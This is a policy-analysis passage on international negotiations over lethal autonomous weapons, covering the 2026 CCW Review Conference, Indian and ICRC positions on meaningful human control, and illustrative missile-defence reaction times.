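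A majority is not enough to make a decision in the CCW, and the Review Conference of 16–21 November did not agree to start negotiations. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, as saying that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". In Deen (2026), *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Tariq Rauf, a former official of the UN's nuclear agency, said that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed at Russia's insistence. Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban, but the United States was among those that opposed a specific mandate for it, according to the Swissinfo report quoted in intlawch's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

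The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028 but left its legal form open. Sessions will be held in March and August–September 2027. Thöni told AFP that the work should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which states may use under regulation, much the same division as in India's working paper. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, because the parties have committed to producing an instrument, which the previous mandate did not do, but any one of them can still prevent it from becoming a treaty.

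For now, the subject has not passed to the General Assembly in the way Pradhan feared. The talks remain in the CCW under the consensus rule, and a political declaration is still possible, so the result suits the policy she recommended. India did not block the outcome, which was reached by consensus, but it is unclear whether India worked for it. Automated Decision Research found India among the more active delegations at the GGE's March 2026 session, with at least five interventions. At another UN meeting in Geneva that June, NDTV reported, an Indian representative said that talks on autonomous weapons must stay grounded in "operational realities". But neither AFP nor Deen reports India's position at the Review Conference, and both name the United States and Russia as the main sources of resistance.

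### What the consensus rule costs

The conference also illustrated the main objection to Pradhan's preferred forum. The consensus rule protects India, but it also lets any other party hold up the work, even over matters unrelated to weapons. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. When the parties met in 2026 to prepare for the Review Conference, Russia would accept the rules of procedure only if observers, including regional organisations, kept to their specialities and made no accusations against states. The chair noted the condition and moved on, according to the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

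The dispute returned in November. Rauf told Deen that Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak. The parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, he said, and spent the whole week in informal talks. In his view, this deprived the conference of its mandate to review the convention.

Pradhan does not weigh this drawback. She treats leaving the CCW as the danger and staying as the safe course, but deadlock in the CCW could itself lead states to negotiate elsewhere. When earlier CCW talks failed to satisfy governments that wanted a ban on cluster munitions, those governments negotiated one themselves through the Oslo Process and adopted it in 2008. Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules on autonomous weapons are increasingly prepared to do the same if the CCW remains blocked, and that much depends on what it produces in 2027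 and 2028. If India wants to avoid a treaty written without it, it therefore has an interest in the CCW reaching a result those states will accept, and a declaration that merely restates the Guiding Principles may not be enough.

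## What the institute's articles and meetings say about human control

Any instrument the CCW's parties draft in 2027 and 2028 will have to address how much control people must keep over a weapon. Researchers at the institute have discussed this since at least 2017. They broadly agree that a person must answer for what a weapon does, but they are much less clear about what that person must be able to do while the weapon is operating.

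### Lele on autonomy and control

*Debating Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lele 2019), an early article on the subject in the institute's *Journal of Defence Studies*, sorts military systems into three levels of autonomy. Ajey Lele, a retired air force officer, then headed the institute's centre on strategic technologies. At the lowest level, a person operates the machine remotely, as with the Predator drone. An automated system, such as the Global Hawk surveillance drone, runs within programmed limits while people mostly monitor it. A fully autonomous system decides on its own operations and may learn. Lele's example is Aegis, a US Navy combat system that can detect, track and attack incoming threats automatically.

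Aegis is an odd choice for the top level, since it dates from the 1970s and Lele himself calls it "dumb". A system that applies fixed rules would be automated rather than autonomous under the distinction Meghna Pradhan drew at the institute in December 2025. Lele seems to use "fully autonomous" to mean that the machine completes the whole sequence from detection to firing, whether or not it exercises anything like judgement. He also wrote that total autonomy does not yet exist and that some human involvement will always remain, if only at a distance.

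Lele argued that missile defence needs this kind of autonomy. A ballistic missile arrives fast and by surprise, so the defence must decide in a split second, which he thought was "only possible if the defence system is fully autonomous". Yet a few paragraphs later he concluded that militaries must keep these weapons "under their effective control". He did not define effective control or explain how a person could exercise it over decisions made that quickly.

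Lele was also worried about accountability. When a soldier attacks the wrong target, responsibility can be traced from whoever pulled the trigger to the commander who gave the order. With an autonomous weapon, investigators may be unable to tell whether the fault was in the program or in the machine's own reasoning. He compared this to a driverless car that drove too slowly on a highway, when it was unclear who should get the ticket.

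The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that a person always makes the decision to launch a weapon, even if its makers describe the machine as "deciding", so the people who plan and order an attack remain accountable for it. But they may not have been able to foresee the error, and blaming a commander for something unforeseeable would be unfair and would do little to prevent the next mistake.

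Lele wanted states to develop norms for research and deployment. He thought these weapons were being developed so quickly that states needed a treaty or other multilateral regime to regulate them, or "even prohibit them if needed", though he did not say what would make a prohibition necessary. He was more open to binding rules than Pradhan was in his later brief.

### How many seconds a person has

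Lele's claim about missile defence can be checked by dividing a missile's distance by its speed, which gives the time left before it arrives. He writes that the radar of the Russian S-400 air defence system can detect targets 600 kilometres away, that its interceptors reach 400 kilometres, and that a warship's close-in gun covers about two miles, or 3.2 kilometres. He puts the speed of hypersonic craft at Mach 5 or more, and Mach 5 is about 1,700 metres a second near sea level. The table also includes an ordinary cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second. Each missile is assumed to fly straight at the defender at constant speed.

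| Moment | Distance | Missile's speed | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-400 radar detects a hypersonic missile | 600 km | 1,700 m/s | About 6 minutes |
| Hypersonic missile comes within reach of S-400 interceptors | 400 km | 1,700 m/s | About 4 minutes |
| Low-flying cruise missile appears over a ship's horizon | 28 km | 300 m/s | About 1½ minutes |
| Cruise missile comes within range of the ship's gun | 3.2 km | 300 m/s | 11 seconds |
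| Hypersonic missile comes within range of the ship's gun | 3.2 km | 1,700 m/s | 2 seconds |

The third row is included because the Earth's curve hides low-flying missiles. If the ship's radar is 20 metres above the sea and the missile flies at 5 metres, the radar cannot detect it until it is about 28 kilometres away, however powerful the radar is. All these times also overstate how long the defender has, since the missile must be hit well before it arrives.

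Lele's claim holds for the last two rows. In two seconds a sailor might press a button, but could not check what the radar had found. The claim is too strong for the first row. An S-400 crew that detected the missile at full range would have about two minutes before it came within reach of their interceptors, enough for a person to look at the track and approve or refuse an attack. Lele's own account of THAAD, an American missile defence system he calls fully autonomous, includes a stage at which "the threat gets confirmed", but he does not say whether a person or a computer confirms it.

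Any useful human control of the gun has to come before a missile appears. The captain can allow automatic fire only in certain directions or in waters without civilian traffic, and can switch on the automatic mode only when an attack seems likely. The crew can also limit the type of target. If they set a minimum speed of 270 metres a second, for example, the gun would ignore airliners, which cruise at about 250, but also most drones and some cruise missiles. To choose that speed, they have to judge whether it would be worse to fire on an airliner or to miss a drone or missile.

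The crew can also keep the ability to abort. Against the cruise missile, someone who was already watching could stop the gun within 11 seconds. Against the hypersonic missile, this ability is useful mainly before the engagement starts, for instance when the crew switch the gun back to manual because a friendly aircraft is approaching. If "effective control" covers these arrangements, Lele's two claims are compatible, but the phrase then means control over when and where the machine may act, not over each shot.

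### The 2017 panel with the Red Cross

The institute had discussed some of this before Lele's article appeared. It hosted a joint panel with the ICRC on new technologies in warfare on 4 October 2017, the month before the GGE first met. The rapporteur's report, ICRC's *New Technologies in Warfare and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), gives the date and summarises what each named speaker argued, mostly in the rapporteur's words.

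The two ICRC speakers concentrated on control during an attack. Jeremy England, who headed its Delhi office, wanted states to determine "the type and degree of human control" that the law and ethics require. He also stressed predictability, because nobody can guarantee that a weapon will comply with the law without knowing roughly how it will behave. Neil Davison, a scientific adviser, argued that a computer program cannot judge proportionality (whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive) or adjust its response accordingly.

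The speakers from IDSA were more interested in responsibility. Rumel Dahiya, its former deputy head, wanted accountability to extend beyond particular attacks to the wider systems that produce and maintain these weapons. Vivek Chadha, who chaired the panel, thought the failure to hold countries responsible for misusing weapons was a bigger problem than controlling how weapons evolve. A consulting fellow named in the report only as Dr Balachandran argued that the law should concentrate on a way of identifying the human responsibility attached to each autonomous system, rather than on bans. He thought regulation should wait until a technology had matured.

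Responsibility and control are related, but a state can have one without much of the other. For example, a law could hold a person responsible for a weapon's mistakes without giving that person any way to prevent them.

Lele spoke about Iran Air flight 655, the airliner that an American warship with the Aegis system shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the ICRC's report, he attributed the error to the similar icons that Aegis used for fighters and transport aircraft. He said some people concluded from the disaster that militaries should not depend on machines, while others concluded that partial autonomy burdens the people who must decide, so the machine should do everything. But the ship's captain had approved the attack, about seven minutes after the airliner took off. He had more time than the S-400 crew would have in the example above and still made a terrible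 mistake. Human approval is therefore not enough if the person has poor information or is under too much pressure to use it well.

### The January 2025 seminar

From 28 to 30 January 2025, the institute hosted a seminar on military AI and LAWS for the defence and foreign ministries. The published booklet, MP-IDSA's *India's Approach to AI in Military Domain & Emerging Technologies* (2025), contains a concept note and a programme. It is good evidence of which questions the organisers thought important and whom they invited, but not of what anyone said.

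One panel on the first day was about safeguards. Jaideep Maolankar, a retired naval test pilot working for a drone company, was due to speak on identifying the "point of human control" in a system's life cycle. The organisers asked when in that cycle states should enforce human control and liability, and how developers, operators and policymakers should share responsibility. R. S. Panwar, a retired general, was to present a "risk hierarchy", which grades military uses of AI by how dangerous they are, including their effect on strategic stability. Such a scheme could require close supervision of an armed drone, for example, but very little of software that schedules repairs.

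The second day dealt with LAWS, with sessions on definitions, on automation and autonomy, and on the cycle of observing and deciding, which autonomous weapons speed up. Lele, by then the institute's deputy director general, moderated one of the panels. The third day was for government representatives only. The programme set aside 75 minutes for the "determinants" of India's position on military AI and LAWS and 45 minutes for its approach to global regulation. The day's conclusions are not public.

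India submitted its working paper to the GGE less than four months later. Like the seminar programme, the paper discusses people's role across a weapon's life cycle. The seminar may have influenced the wording, but India's diplomats did not need the institute to suggest the idea, because Amandeep Singh Gill had already brought it into the GGE in 2018 with his "sunrise slide". The seminar shows that officials and researchers were working on human control together, which makes it harder to treat the institute's later publications as an outside view.

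### The December 2025 meeting

The institute returned to the subject at a staff meeting on 22 December 2025, where Pradhan spoke. According to MP-IDSA's *Role of Legal Autonomous Weapons Systems in Modern Day Warfare* (2025), she identified meaningful human control as a "central yet unresolved issue", which gets harder when a weapon acts within seconds or milliseconds. She also warned that faster decisions leave people less time to deliberate and make accidental escalation more likely.

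In the discussion, participants said that in high-speed missile defence and drone interception, decisions are "effectively pre-delegated to machines". This is close to Lele's position in 2019, but "pre-delegated" is more exact because it implies that somebody made a decision earlier. That decision should count as control only if it was specific enough for the person to know roughly what the machine would attack. Otherwise every autonomous weapon would be under human control, since somebody switched it on.

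Participants also disagreed about who should answer for a weapon that keeps learning after deployment and changes unpredictably. They considered the operator, the commander, the developer and the state. The meeting report records no agreement on this.

### India's official wording

In her MP-IDSA brief, Pradhan places India among states that "stress upon the retention of 'meaningful human control'". India's working paper of May 2025 does not use that phrase. It calls "human judgement and oversight" essential and says these "may take various forms" at various stages of the life cycle, depending on the weapon and the circumstances. It uses the word "control" only to describe how autonomy relates to the degree of human oversight and control, not to set a requirement.

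India used almost the same words on 24 November 2026, three days after the Review Conference ended. IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies* (2026) quotes India's UN ambassador, P. Harish, telling the Security Council that "human judgement and oversight remain essential" and that responsibility for these systems "must always rest with humans". The president of the ICRC spoke in the same debate with a different emphasis. According to the title of the ICRC's published statement (2026), no weapon should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control".

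India has therefore accepted human judgement and, like the GGE in its Guiding Principles, human responsibility, but not the demand for meaningful human control. The difference could matter greatly if, for example, a commander sends a loitering munition over a valley for six hours to attack any armoured vehicle it finds, and nobody can contact it after launch. Engineers have tested it, lawyers have reviewed it, and the commander chose the valley. In the fourth hour, a column of refugees arrives and passes close to an armoured vehicle. India could argue that people had exercised judgement and oversight at several stages, though all of these came before launch. A rule requiring control during use would oblige someone to watch the munition and be able to call it off, or would keep the flight short enough for the commander to predict who would be in the valley.

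Supporters of the stricter view reject this kind of substitution. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages "cannot substitute" for control when the weapon is used, and that armed forces may have to design some weapons to work at human speed. That would be reasonable for the munition over the valley, where there are hours to spare, but a ship's gun working at human speed would be too slow to stop the missile.

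In its working paper, India also defines fully autonomous weapons as those with no human in the "cumulative execution" of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. If a person performed any one of these functions, a government could argue that the weapon was not fully autonomous and so fell outside the only prohibition that India supports.

The paper also asks the GGE not to prejudge how far states are responsible for wrongful acts, and it assigns ultimate responsibility to the "human operator/user". This is narrower than Dahiya's view in 2017. Under it, the sailor with two seconds to react might have to answer for speed settings someone else chose. Harish's phrase "with humans" is broader and could include commanders and designers.

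India's wording permits close supervision as well as very little, so none of this proves that India wants weapons without supervision. India insists that IHL applies in full, which would require the commander in the valley to take precautions. It also supports fail-safe mechanisms, automatic deactivation and training for commanders, but only as voluntary measures. "Meaningful human control" is also vague enough for a state to accept the phrase and interpret it weakly. Whether a rule uses the phrase matters less than whether it specifies what the person must know and be able to do.

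### The Red Cross's stricter test

The ICRC has tried to specify this. It used the phrase "meaningful human control" in the title of a statement during the Review Conference, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), but its detailed proposal depends little on the phrase. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, because a sensor triggers the strike when something matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a military vehicle. To obey the law, the commander must therefore judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. This is feasible only if there are few possible strikes.

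The ICRC would ban outright autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot adequately understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to attack people directly. For other autonomous weapons, a treaty would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and would allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It would also require effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, or self-destruction where necessary.

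The munition over the valley would probably fail this test because it flies for a long time, civilians are present and nobody supervises it. The ship's gun does much better because it fires at objects that are military by nature, usually far from civilians, and crews can already cancel or suspend an attack, as the ICRC notes. Against a hypersonic missile, however, nobody could intervene once the gun had started firing, so "timely intervention" would have to include switching it off beforehand.

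Land-based missile defence is a harder case. Lele's list of autonomous weapons includes Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets and shells. Such systems often protect towns, so a strict reading of the rule about civilians could forbid them where they save the most lives. A treaty could exempt interceptors aimed only at incoming munitions, but drafters would have to word the exemption carefully because falling debris can also kill people.

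The ICRC and India disagree most sharply about autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC would ban them all, whereas India would ban the use of only those that are fully autonomous and cannot comply with IHL, and would regulate the rest. India has a similar concern to the ICRC's, arguing in its working paper that the main legal and ethical questions come from leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. It would therefore confine the rules to LAWS designed for use against humans. This would leave out weapons designed to attack objects, although these can also kill people. The ICRC considers civilian objects in military use especially difficult, because a truck carrying ammunition may look the same to a sensor as one carrying food.

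### DRDO's framework for trustworthy AI

India wants each government to implement any international rules according to its own policies, so its domestic safeguards matter. The main safeguard Pradhan discusses is the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the defence ministry's research agency, published it in October 2024. The institute's seminar three months later included two talks on it.

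In her MP-IDSA brief, Pradhan calls the framework a "welcome step". It sets standards for reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness and privacy, and has developers assess military AI according to risk. She writes that it also uses built-in safeguards to keep a human in the loop and checks compliance with IHL throughout a system's life. The government has begun to mention such work abroad. IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026) quotes an Indian member of parliament telling the UN General Assembly's First Committee that October that India had "a domestic framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of AI in defence". She probably meant DRDO's framework, since the principles overlap, but the news report does not name it.

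Good testing would help a weapon meet part of the ICRC's test, because a commander can foresee the effects of a reliable weapon more easily than those of an erratic one. But a trustworthy weapon is not necessarily under human control. An armed force might have less reason to supervise a weapon closely once it had passed every reliability test, and none of Pradhan's five headings requires anyone to be able to stop an attack. Much therefore depends on the human-in-the-loop safeguards and on whether anyone outside the defence ministry checks them. Pradhan does not discuss outside checks.

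Her own recommendation asks for more human control than the Indian government has publicly accepted, which researchers at the institute have rarely done. She wants defence planners to ensure that any autonomous weapon prototypes made in India have "meaningful human-in-the-loop controls". Taken literally, this would require a person to approve each attack, ruling out both the munition over the valley and the automatic mode of a ship's gun. She may have meant something looser, since participants at her own talk seven months later accepted that fast defences cannot work that way. She offers the recommendation as advice on Indian weapons, not as an international rule, and gives no sign that she thinks it conflicts with government policy.
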